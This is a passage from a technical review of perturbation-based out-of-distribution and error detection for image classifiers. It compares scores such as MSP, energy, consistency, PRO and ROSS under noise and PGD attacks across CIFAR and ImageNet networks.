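The logit displacement ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change in the logits, √(Σ Δᵢ²), where Δᵢ is the change in the logit of class i. The rule mentioned earlier, that a perturbation can change the predicted class only if the clean margin m is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖, takes three steps to prove:

1. Suppose class j overtakes the original top class a. Then zₐ + Δₐ ≤ zⱼ + Δⱼ, so zₐ − zⱼ ≤ Δⱼ − Δₐ.
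2. The margin is the smallest gap between a and any other class. Therefore m ≤ zₐ − zⱼ ≤ |Δₐ| + |Δⱼ|.
3. For any numbers u and v, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), because the right side exceeds the left by (u − v)². Therefore |Δₐ| + |Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · √(Δₐ² + Δⱼ²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

A prediction with a margin of 3 therefore keeps its class unless the displacement is at least 2.12. But a large displacement doesn't always change the prediction. For example, adding 10 to every logit causes a large displacement but leaves every probability the same.

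Kalita and Singh use this inequality to predict stability from the clean margin alone. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, they record √2 times the largest displacement that any of the six operators causes. They set a threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of these values and certify as stable any new image whose margin exceeds it. At most 5% of new images should then be certified and still change class. In 84 test runs, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and the share that were certified but changed class never exceeded 0.3%. Running the operators on certified images to check label stability would therefore add almost no information. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the first 1,000, so it does not cover OOD images.

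### The redundancy condition

Label stability and confidence deviation depend only on the clean logits and on how the operators change them. Suppose that, among images with the same clean logits, these changes follow the same distribution for correct and wrong predictions. The changes then add no information about correctness beyond the clean logits. Kalita and Singh prove that, in this case, no score computed from the clean logits and the two stability measures has a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the clean logits alone. The earlier example in which all margins shrink equally is a special case.

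Comparing the separate AUROCs of MSP and a stability score cannot settle whether stability adds information. The stability score could beat MSP and still be redundant, because some other function of the clean logits might do equally well. It could also have a lower AUROC than MSP but improve detection when the two are combined.

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) make the related argument that gradients do not explain the performance of gradient-based detectors. They propose a gradient-free detector that improves on earlier baselines.

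The redundancy proof uses "correct" and "wrong" only as two labels, so it also holds for "ID" and "OOD". Perturbing an image can therefore add information only if ID and OOD images with the same clean logits tend to respond differently to the perturbation.

### The test at a fixed margin

Kalita and Singh tested the condition for classification errors by comparing images with similar margins. They froze seven networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer for each one on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, two other sets of photographs and a set of retinal scans. With three random seeds, this gave 84 runs of 1,000 images each. They sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the average displacement separated correct from wrong predictions within a group.

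AUROC averaged 51.5%, close to chance, and was above 50% in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability reached 53.5% within the groups. The operators moved the logits of correctly and wrongly classified images by similar amounts, so the margin largely determined which predictions changed.

The test used only groups with at least five correct and five wrong predictions. A network with 98% accuracy makes about 20 errors on 1,000 images, enough for at most four groups, so the test provides less evidence about confident errors, which are rare. Another weakness is that it used the length of the displacement, which leaves out direction and includes any rise shared by all logits, even though such a rise has no effect on the softmax.

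Other results from the same preprint partly fill these gaps. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the AUROC for detecting errors was 50.8% for label stability, 69.2% for consistency and 77.3% for the margin. Label stability and confidence deviation both depend on the direction of the logit change, but adding them to a model that already used MSP and the margin lowered AUROC by 0.1 points.

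Consistency was also worse than MSP at detecting errors over all clean images:

| Networks | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen | 87.6 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 70.0 |
| Transformers, frozen | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 70.7 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 78.1 |

On the fully trained networks, averaging the predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies reached an AUROC of 93.9%, better than MSP. Extra copies can therefore help even when the disagreement between their predictions does not. They also add computing time, since the consistency score needs seven passes through the network and took about 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

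All of these results concern errors on ID images. A misclassified photograph of a cat still comes from the distribution the network learned, so the network may respond as smoothly around it as around a correctly classified cat. The training-coverage explanation predicts larger logit changes for OOD images, not for every wrong prediction, so the AUROC of 51.5% is not evidence against it.

### The missing test for ID and OOD images

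The corresponding OOD test would mix ID and OOD images, group them by clean margin and measure how well displacement separates ID from OOD images within each group. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Liang and colleagues compared gradients at equal clean scores and found steeper scores around ID images, but they showed this in plots and did not measure the displacement caused by a perturbation.

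Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, come close to such a test. They used CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with class names, with ImageNet as the ID set and iNaturalist as the OOD set. Under a strong change in contrast, confidence fell further for overconfident OOD images than for unconfident ID images. They describe these images as having similar confidence before the change, but they show the difference in scatter plots and do not report an AUROC at fixed confidence. They also found that, within both the ID and the OOD data, more confident images lost more confidence, which could explain part of the difference if the selected OOD images started with higher confidence.

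The CoVer detector averages the confidence in the original image and in corrupted copies. At the strongest contrast setting, the mean AUROC over four OOD sets was 74.2% for the corrupted copy alone, 90.8% for the original image alone, and 91.8% for the average of their confidences. If the copy's confidence were an increasing function of the original confidence, averaging the two would not change the order of the images, so the AUROC would stay the same. The copy therefore contains some information that the original image's MSP does not, although another function of the original image's logits might contain it too. The choice of corruption also matters, since only 5 of the 18 corruptions improved the mean AUROC at this strength.

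In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) blend an auxiliary image into both the test image and an ID image of the predicted class, then compare the two results. They say this helps tell ID from OOD images even when the clean scores are almost identical. They support the method with a theorem that, for linear models, if an OOD image has higher confidence than the ID image, some auxiliary image makes the comparison expose the OOD image.

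But a linear model cannot show that blending adds information. If λ is the test image's share of the blend and x′ is the auxiliary image, then

f(λx + (1 − λ)x′) = λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(x′)

The result depends on the test image x only through its clean logit f(x). An ID and an OOD image with the same clean logit therefore get the same result with every auxiliary image. If blending adds information in a real network, that information must come from the network's nonlinearity.

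*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) also shows individual examples of correctly and wrongly classified images with equal MSP but different stability. Like the pair of images in the ROSS paper, these examples show that such a difference can occur, but not how often it does.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained two small networks to detect errors. One received only the highest logits from the clean image, and the other received those plus the logits from five transformed copies. The first network is a fairer baseline than MSP because it can learn which function of the clean logits works best. They also applied the method to images from new classes and new datasets.

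### OOD tests on 14 CIFAR-10 networks

Kalita and Singh tested OOD detection on 14 publicly available networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 house-number images and 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. Before running the tests, they predicted that consistency would not beat the energy score or the Mahalanobis score on house numbers, or MSP on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Both predictions were correct:

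| Score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Energy score | 88.9 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis score | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Consistency, all six operators | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency, noise only | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Label stability | 68.4 | 72.5 |

Label stability probably does so badly because it can take only seven values. Many ID and OOD images keep their class in all six copies, so the score cannot rank them against each other.

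They had not predicted that consistency under noise alone would beat MSP on house numbers, but it did in 39 of 42 runs. This fits the ROSS results, in which the MAD of the GEN score also worked best on house numbers.

With a single operator, the consistency score ranks images that keep their class above all those that change it, then ranks each group by how little the MSP moves. MSP moves less for confident predictions because the softmax is flatter there, so much of the 91.0% probably reflects confidence. The extra two points suggest that adding noise also provides information about house numbers that MSP does not capture. The clean logits may still contain this information, because the comparison was with particular scores rather than the best function of the logits.

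The gain is also small. Out of every 100 pairs of an ID image and a house-number image, the noise score ranks two more pairs correctly than MSP. The 42 runs come from only 14 trained networks, each tested on three random samples of images, so they are not independent. On CIFAR-100, the noise score is 0.7 points worse than MSP.

Stability could still be useful for OOD detection even though the consistency score lost to MSP, because that score measures only stability and leaves out the clean MSP. PRO, which starts from the clean score, improved MSP's AUROC on house numbers and CIFAR-100. To find out whether stability adds information for OOD detection, Kalita and Singh would have to combine it with the clean logits, as they combined it with MSP and the margin for ID errors.

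### When noise or an attack misleads the confidence

Consistency does help with ID images when the clean confidence is misleading. Kalita and Singh tested the same 14 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10-C. On images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and consistency beat the logit margin at detecting errors by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Confidence deviation and label stability under blur alone reached 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin.

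Blur removes part of the noise. If the predicted class changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original prediction. Blurring can therefore affect two noisy images with the same logits differently, depending on whether the original prediction was correct. The redundancy condition fails in this case.

A detector needs suitable training data to use this information. When Kalita and Singh trained a model on labelled images with the same kind of noise, adding the stability measures to the confidence scores improved AUROC by 13 points. Training on other kinds of noise reduced the gain to 6.7 points, and training on clean images reduced it to 0.9.

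Consistency can also help detect attacked images. A PGD attack with a budget of 2/255 made the networks so confident in wrong classes that MSP separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 37.0%, worse than chance. Consistency reached 82.9%. An attacker who also aims for stable predictions can defeat this check, but loses most of the attack's success.

An ordinary OOD photograph contains no added noise or attack that blur or compression could remove. That may be why consistency helps much less with house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, even when the network is overconfident about them.

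## Attacks on in-distribution images compared with attacks on out-of-distribution images

An attacker can fool a detector by lowering the score of an ID image until the detector rejects it, or by raising the score of an OOD image until the detector accepts it. If OOD scores are more fragile, raising them should harm detection more than lowering ID scores under the same limit on perturbation size. Stoica and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks that had not been robustly trained, which gives a second test of the claim.

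The comparison is valid only if each attack changes just one group of images. According to the appendix of the ROSS paper, PGD-min lowers the scores of ID images and PGD-max raises those of OOD images. The appendix doesn't state outright that the other group stays unperturbed, but the paper follows the set-up of Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, who leave the other group unperturbed. Both attacks take 40 PGD steps along the gradient of the detection score.

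As with the ROSS noise, it is unclear whether the budget applies before or after normalisation. If it applies after, 4/255 is only about one grey level. This uncertainty affects comparisons with other papers, but not the comparison between the two attacks.

### Attacks on ordinary detection scores

Each cell gives the AUROC, in percent, first after lowering the ID scores and then after raising the OOD scores:

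| Score | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.44 / 57.81 | 48.73 / 25.06 | 27.89 / 3.76 | 49.66 / 43.06 | 32.40 / 21.83 | 18.46 / 5.73 |
| Energy score | 72.34 / 55.20 | 51.22 / 22.85 | 20.79 / 3.24 | 48.83 / 47.35 | 20.47 / 22.73 | 2.11 / 5.23 |
| GEN | 72.01 / 56.93 | 52.36 / 24.07 | 26.04 / 3.51 | 49.92 / 47.02 | 23.24 / 23.29 | 3.69 / 5.87 |
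| fDBD | 76.23 / 69.51 | 58.89 / 43.52 | 35.54 / 17.86 | 54.74 / 51.21 | 32.94 / 30.40 | 11.03 / 11.02 |

On CIFAR-10, raising OOD scores reduces AUROC more than lowering ID scores does, for every detection score and perturbation budget tested. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, MSP has an AUROC of 89.83% on unattacked images. At a budget of 4/255, it loses 41 points when the attack lowers ID scores and 65 points when the attack raises OOD scores.

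The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. Raising OOD scores does slightly more damage at 2/255, but the order reverses for the energy score at 4/255 and also for GEN at 8/255. Only MSP keeps a large difference in the original direction. FPR95 does not show the reversal, but at 8/255 it is above 99.7% for the energy score and GEN under both attacks, which is too close to its maximum to be informative.

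Stoica and colleagues average their results over six OOD sets, so their tables can't show whether house numbers and MNIST digits respond as differently to attacks as they did to noise. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

### Why AUROC is not a score shift

An attack's effect on AUROC depends on which images move and what scores they started with. But there is a useful baseline. If lowering subtracts a constant c from every ID score, an ID image still beats an OOD image when

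g(ID) − c > g(OOD)

Raising every OOD score by c gives the same condition, so the two attacks produce the same AUROC. A difference between them means that the shifts differ, although it doesn't show which group has the larger average shift. In this invented example, the ID scores shift more on average, but raising the OOD scores does more harm:

| | MSP before | MSP after | Average shift | AUROC after |
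|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores lowered | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.50 | 0.173 | 78% |
| OOD scores raised | 0.95, 0.93, 0.40 | 0.995, 0.995, 0.60 | 0.103 | 33% |

Most of the fall in the ID scores comes from one image. The scores of two of the OOD images need to rise only slightly to exceed those of all three ID images.

The flattening of the softmax distorts the average shift but not AUROC. MSP is an increasing function of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no ceiling. The perturbation that raises MSP most therefore also raises the log-odds most, and the images have the same order on both scales. PGD also takes the same steps on either scale, apart from rounding, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. So the softmax ceiling cannot by itself explain the differences in AUROC.

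### What the reversal suggests

The energy score results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The energy score has no ceiling, yet the difference between the two attacks at 4/255 is 28 points, compared with 24 for MSP. On these networks, the attacks must therefore move the logits of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images differently.

On CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255, attacks that raise OOD scores reduce the AUROC of MSP, the energy score and GEN to between 5% and 6%. Attacks that lower ID scores reduce it to 18.46% for MSP but to 2.11% for the energy score. The reversal therefore comes from how far an attack can lower ID scores.

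One possible reason is that MSP is hard to lower once several classes tie. As the attack lowers the top class's probability, another class overtakes it and must be lowered too. If two classes tie and the others have almost no probability, MSP is still about 0.5, which may be higher than the MSP of many unattacked OOD images. By contrast, the energy score can keep falling if all logits fall together.

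The GEN result suggests that the attack on MSP was also weak. GEN uses the same class probabilities as MSP, but lowering the GEN score reduces AUROC to 3.69%, so an attack that flattens the whole distribution would probably lower MSP further too. *HALO* (2025) uses this kind of attack against softmax scores, pushing the probabilities towards or away from equal values. Running it on the CIFAR-100 network would show whether MSP is hard to lower or whether PGD failed to find the right perturbation.

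Under either explanation, the CIFAR-100 results give little support to the idea that OOD logits are generally more fragile. Whether scores shift more for in-distribution or OOD images depends on which combination of logits the score uses.

### Direction and image group change together

The two attacks change different images and push the score in opposite directions. If scores were easier to raise than to lower for every image, attacks on OOD images would do more harm than attacks on ID images, even if both kinds of image were equally fragile.

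Attacks on ID images lower confidence more easily than they raise it. In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), a PGD attack lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-100 ResNet from 0.916 to 0.747, but the opposite attack raised it only to 0.951. In another test in the same paper, which started from images with a confidence near 80% or 90%, an attack needed notably fewer queries to lower confidence by 10 points than to raise it by the same amount.

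The softmax function partly explains this. Raising an MSP from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the log-odds by 0.81, while lowering it to 0.7 reduces them by only 0.54. The results therefore don't prove that logits are easier to push down, but they give no sign that scores are generally easier to raise, which would be the simplest alternative explanation for the CIFAR-10 results.

A complete experiment would test four cases by raising and lowering the scores of both ID and OOD images. Stoica and colleagues report only the two that harm detection, lowering ID scores and raising OOD scores. An attacker has no reason to try the other two, which would improve detection, but they would separate the effect of the score change's direction from that of the image group.

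### The same comparison on other networks

A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gives similar results. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked each group separately with a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255. They averaged the AUROC over eight OOD sets, including MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, flowers and birds. The table again gives the AUROC after lowering ID scores and after raising OOD scores:

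| Score | Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 | Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 44.8 / 17.2 | 26.9 / 12.9 |
| OpenMax | 34.6 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 16.6 |
| Mahalanobis score | 13.6 / 49.5 | 5.3 / 27.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 42.7 / 44.6 | 36.5 / 36.1 |

OpenMax replaces the softmax with a layer that adjusts the logits using a statistical model of each class. Its results follow the pattern of the energy score in the ROSS experiments, where raising OOD scores does more harm on CIFAR-10 and lowering ID scores does more harm on CIFAR-100. With MSP, the same attack does more harm on both datasets. The reversal on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably not specific to one network.

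The Mahalanobis score reverses the order on both datasets, with attacks on in-distribution images doing much more harm. The score is minus the squared distance from the features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the training features. The reversal may be due to the fact that an attacker can lower the score by moving the features in many directions away from all the class means, but can raise it only by bringing them close to a particular mean. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, and the two attacks then do almost equal harm.

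The order is also inconsistent for models that predict a whole distribution over possible class probabilities, called Dirichlet models. Kopetzki and colleagues tested four of them with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set. They limited the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value, and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). The table gives this area after attacks on ID images and on OOD images:

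| Model | No attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 47.2 / 40.7 | 22.4 / 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 30.0 / 30.7 | 17.9 / 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 59.2 / 57.2 | 28.9 / 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 45.4 / 46.5 | 21.7 / 34.6 |

For PostNet, whether attacks on ID or OOD images do more harm depends on the length of the perturbation. For EvNet, attacks on ID images do much more harm than attacks on OOD images at a length of 0.5. These models compute their scores differently from the CIFAR classifiers, so the results don't contradict the CIFAR-10 findings for MSP. But they do show that OOD attacks don't do more harm than ID attacks in every neural network.

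### Large pretrained models

Earlier studies had shown that attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images could work, but mostly measured only one of the two. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) perturbed OOD images to evade detectors including ODIN. The detectors caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD images but missed up to 99.8% of the perturbed ones.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, asked whether large pretrained models were any safer. He used a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. On unattacked images, its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 97.98%, above a human benchmark of about 96%. He then took up to 30 signed-gradient steps to raise the scores of 128 OOD images:

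| Detector and OOD set | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, CIFAR-10 | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis score, CIFAR-10 | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score, CIFAR-10 | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | below 10 |
| Mahalanobis score, house numbers | 99.40 | 34.47 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score, house numbers | 97.19 | 43.22 |

The CLIP detector needs no fine-tuning because it compares an image with the names of the ID and OOD classes, but it was the easiest detector to fool. Images of house numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images before the attack and harder afterwards. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD detection is more vulnerable.

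The paper shows only one attack that makes a detector treat an in-distribution image as out-of-distribution. The perturbation raised the Mahalanobis distance of a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab from about 1,000 to 2,800. In the other direction, a perturbation lowered the distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to 600, so the detector treated it as in-distribution. The paper includes no measured comparison of the two directions, and two images are too few to show which group is more fragile.

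Image size also makes the budgets hard to compare between papers. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images before attacking them, which let the attack change 144 times as many pixel values. When he attacked the original 32 × 32 images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at 1/255 fell only to 93.11%, compared with 41.33% for the enlarged images.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. In a separate test, the networks' Mahalanobis scores had AUROCs of 56.14% and 54.94% under attack, while the average of the two scores had an AUROC of 68.67%. Averaging their relative Mahalanobis scores gave an AUROC of 78.64%.

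### PRO, ODIN and ROSS under attack

Because PRO lowers scores and ODIN raises them, Stoica and colleagues expected each to resist attacks in only one direction. They designed ROSS to resist both. The table gives the AUROC after lowering ID scores and after raising OOD scores:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
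|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 69.08 / 52.57 | 50.43 / 25.85 | 24.81 / 5.62 | 54.01 / 52.81 | 27.76 / 31.36 | 4.75 / 10.90 |
| PRO with GEN | 81.80 / 73.01 | 71.85 / 41.28 | 55.99 / 10.54 | 50.33 / 51.45 | 24.03 / 22.78 | 3.71 / 3.93 |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.65 / 74.88 | 72.38 / 47.59 | 54.11 / 19.62 | 58.93 / 50.76 | 38.82 / 28.38 | 15.18 / 9.31 |
| ROSS with MSP | 77.65 / 77.65 | 69.71 / 69.98 | 52.29 / 52.65 | 60.73 / 61.12 | 52.73 / 52.84 | 38.00 / 37.54 |
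| ROSS with energy | 78.01 / 80.57 | 71.48 / 69.96 | 56.99 / 51.17 | 62.96 / 63.96 | 56.44 / 57.56 | 43.78 / 43.92 |
| ROSS with GEN | 78.75 / 78.78 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 | 63.24 / 64.19 | 56.66 / 57.69 | 43.73 / 43.94 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 80.98 / 81.02 | 74.34 / 74.58 | 59.10 / 58.81 | 64.47 / 65.42 | 57.13 / 58.48 | 42.59 / 44.72 |

PRO's results only partly fit the expectation. On CIFAR-10, it improves GEN and fDBD under both attacks. At 2/255, PRO helps GEN more when the attack raises OOD scores (16 points) than when it lowers ID scores (10 points). At 4/255, the difference between the two attacks is 28 points without PRO and 31 with it, so PRO's weakness mostly comes from GEN. At 8/255, the results match the expectation, with PRO adding 30 points when the attack lowers ID scores and only 7 when it raises OOD scores. PRO's own steps are much smaller than an attack of this size,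 so they may be too short to bring a strongly perturbed OOD image back to a low score. On CIFAR-100, PRO makes fDBD slightly worse at every budget when the attack raises OOD scores.

The text of the ROSS paper swaps ODIN's two results for CIFAR-100 at 4/255 and concludes that ODIN is weaker when OOD scores rise. The table shows that ODIN is weaker when in-distribution scores fall, as expected from the paper's argument. But ODIN's input perturbation may not be the cause, because the energy score uses no such perturbation and its results have the same order. On CIFAR-10, ODIN is much weaker when OOD scores rise, as are the scores without a defence.

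ROSS performs almost equally well under both attacks, but that doesn't mean ID and OOD scores are equally fragile. The attack follows the gradient of the underlying score, without the noise, the median or the reward for stability. Noise can disrupt a perturbation designed for the unperturbed network. With less noise, the difference between the attacks returns, as the CIFAR-10 results for ROSS with GEN show:

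| Noise level σ | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 65.98 / 55.65 | 44.82 / 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 71.11 / 66.65 | 54.90 / 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.41 / 57.21 | 55.80 / 50.46 |

At a noise level of 0.25, ROSS loses little under attack because it barely works on unattacked images. Even at a noise level of 0.1, an attack of 8/255 leaves it only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100.

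An attack on the full ROSS detector could do more damage than an attack on the underlying score alone. Stoica and colleagues tried one on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, using five noisy copies and averaging gradients over random noise, but ROSS's AUROC was about three points higher than under the attack on the underlying score. They argue that gradients without noise guide the attack more precisely. However, the best possible attack on ROSS must do at least as much harm as any other attack within the same budget, so their adaptive attack fell at least about three points short of the best one.

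*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested three scores used by another kind of detector, one that identifies attacked images, and found that each score was most vulnerable when the attack targeted it directly. For one score, the system withstood 75.6% of direct attacks and 81.6% of attacks that targeted another score. This suggests that the ROSS figures are best read as upper estimates of its robustness.

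## Models trained to be robust

The attacks in the previous section targeted networks without robust training. If training keeps scores steady only near the images it covers, then training on altered copies of each image should make ID scores even steadier, do little for OOD scores and widen the difference in how much they shift. Chen and colleagues expected this and recommended using PRO with adversarially trained networks. They describe the network behind their best CIFAR-10 results as adversarially trained, but it learned from randomly altered images, probably without any attacks, which is corruption-robust training. Other papers provide evidence on adversarial training in the strict sense, but they did not measure score shifts directly.

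### What kind of training the LRR network had

Chen and colleagues took the network from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust image classifiers. They call it LRR, short for learning rate rewinding, which is a method for pruning a network. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, used it to make networks smaller without losing robustness:

1. Train the network fully.
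2. Remove 20% of the remaining weights.
3. Keep the values of the other weights, but restart the schedule that makes training updates smaller over time, and train again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. Thirteen rounds remove about 95% of the weights.

Pruning is separate from the choice of training images, for which Diffenderfer and colleagues tried three options. They used unmodified images, images with random Gaussian noise, and AugMix. AugMix applies randomly chosen alterations to an image and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network when its predictions for different versions of the same image disagree. The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks, in percent, on clean CIFAR-10 test images and on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C:

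| Training images | Unpruned, clean / corrupted | Pruned by LRR to 95%, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.1 / 73.7 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| AugMix | 95.5 / 89.2 | 96.1 / 89.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9 / 85.6 | 93.9 / 86.3 |

AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images by 14 to 16 points, while pruning adds at most two, so the method's name, LRR, refers to the part that contributes less to robustness.

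The RobustBench leaderboard describes a single network from this paper as trained with AugMix and pruned to 95%. Its accuracy is 96.66% on clean images and 90.94% on corrupted ones, which is consistent with the larger LRR networks in the paper. Chen and colleagues almost certainly used this network, since they say they mainly chose top models from the leaderboard's list for common corruptions.

AugMix picks its alterations at random, whereas adversarial training searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. Diffenderfer and colleagues contrast their method with a competitor that needed a computationally demanding adversarial training procedure. The LRR network's high accuracy on clean images also suggests that it was not adversarially trained. It is more accurate than OpenOOD's default model, whereas *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that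 all the benchmark's models with high robustness to attacks of 8/255 were noticeably less accurate on clean images than ordinary models.

Chen and colleagues derive stable ID scores mathematically from a low average loss under the worst perturbation, but AugMix does not minimise that loss. The LRR network might still have a low worst-case loss for perturbations as tiny as PRO's, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

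### PRO on the LRR network

Chen and colleagues plotted how far the LRR network's MSP moved after one gradient step, and found larger shifts for OOD images than for ID images. These plots also come without averages, so they cannot show whether robust training widens the difference. Their detection results allow a numerical comparison. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, in percent, for the LRR network:

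| OOD test set | MSP | MSP with PRO | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 44.92 / 89.42 | 30.92 / 89.82 | 60.02 / 88.80 | 29.56 / 91.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 34.62 / 91.15 | 24.59 / 91.47 | 46.17 / 91.45 | 21.96 / 94.48 |
| MNIST (far) | 19.68 / 94.07 | 27.78 / 91.98 | 12.48 / 96.89 | 13.20 / 96.44 |
| SVHN (far) | 38.49 / 90.89 | 22.87 / 92.41 | 63.77 / 89.93 | 12.98 / 96.92 |
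| Textures (far) | 22.50 / 93.33 | 27.13 / 92.32 | 27.04 / 94.15 | 20.86 / 95.16 |
| Places365 (far) | 36.89 / 90.91 | 24.86 / 91.70 | 47.60 / 91.64 | 20.39 / 95.13 |
| Average of six | 32.85 / 91.63 | 26.36 / 91.62 | 42.85 / 92.14 | 19.82 / 95.00 |

With MSP, PRO lowers the average FPR95 by 6.5 points, similar to the 5.8-point drop on the default model. Average AUROC doesn't change, because gains on house numbers and near-OOD images cancel out losses on MNIST and Textures.

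With robust training, PRO improves GEN about twice as much as it does on the default model. It lowers FPR95 by 23.0 points instead of 11.4 and raises AUROC by 2.9 points instead of 1.5. Part of this gain again makes up for GEN's poor performance without perturbation. Compared with unperturbed MSP, GEN with PRO still lowers FPR95 by 13.0 points, versus 7.6 on the default model.

Images of house numbers show the largest change. Without a perturbation, GEN's FPR95 on them is 63.77% with the LRR network, more than twice the 28.14% with the default model. The LRR network evidently gives many of these images scores that are too high, but a small perturbation lowers most of those scores.

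On the LRR network, PRO lowers near-OOD FPR95 by over 10 points compared with the best earlier methods, a result Chen and colleagues highlight. This margin depends on using the LRR network for both methods. The nearest-neighbour detector KNN does worse on that network than on the default model, with an FPR95 of 45.46% instead of 37.64% on CIFAR-100 images. GEN with PRO on the LRR network beats KNN on the default model by about 8 points on each near-OOD set.

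### The same test on other corruption-robust networks

Chen and colleagues also tested three other CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. One is a ResNeXt trained with AugMix and not pruned. The other two are ensembles called CARD-Decks, which Diffenderfer and colleagues built from several pruned networks, half of them trained with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. The members of the Binary-CARD-Deck have binary weights. Their training never adjusts the weights, and only selects which random weights to keep. The table gives averages over the six OOD sets:

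| Network | MSP | MSP with PRO | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ResNet-18 | 37.21 / 89.83 | 31.38 / 90.06 | 41.04 / 90.30 | 29.60 / 91.79 |
| LRR | 32.85 / 91.63 | 26.36 / 91.62 | 42.85 / 92.14 | 19.82 / 95.00 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 25.19 / 92.26 | 25.13 / 92.25 | 24.23 / 93.22 | 23.92 / 93.36 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.41 / 93.47 | 23.09 / 93.68 | 21.42 / 93.67 | 23.91 / 94.13 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.15 / 92.23 | 29.12 / 91.77 | 25.15 / 92.60 | 27.21 / 92.68 |

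Of the four robust networks, only LRR gains more from PRO than the default model does. With unperturbed MSP, all four already detect OOD images better than the default model does, so PRO has less to correct.

The AugMix ResNeXt is the most useful comparison because both it and the LRR network were trained on AugMix images. PRO lowers the FPR95 of GEN by 23.0 points on the LRR network but by only 0.3 on the ResNeXt, so AugMix alone cannot explain the large gain. The cause could be differences in architecture or pruning, or it could be chance, since Chen and colleagues had only one checkpoint of the LRR network. This comparison supports the recommendation in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) to check detectors across different architectures and training sets.

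On the ResNeXt, PRO changes GEN's AUROC by at most 0.03 points on either near-OOD set. The perturbation selected in the search for settings was probably very small, which suggests that larger ones did not improve detection on the validation images. With MSP, the average is stable, but FPR95 falls from 27.87% to 17.23% on house numbers and rises from 13.66% to 19.27% on MNIST.

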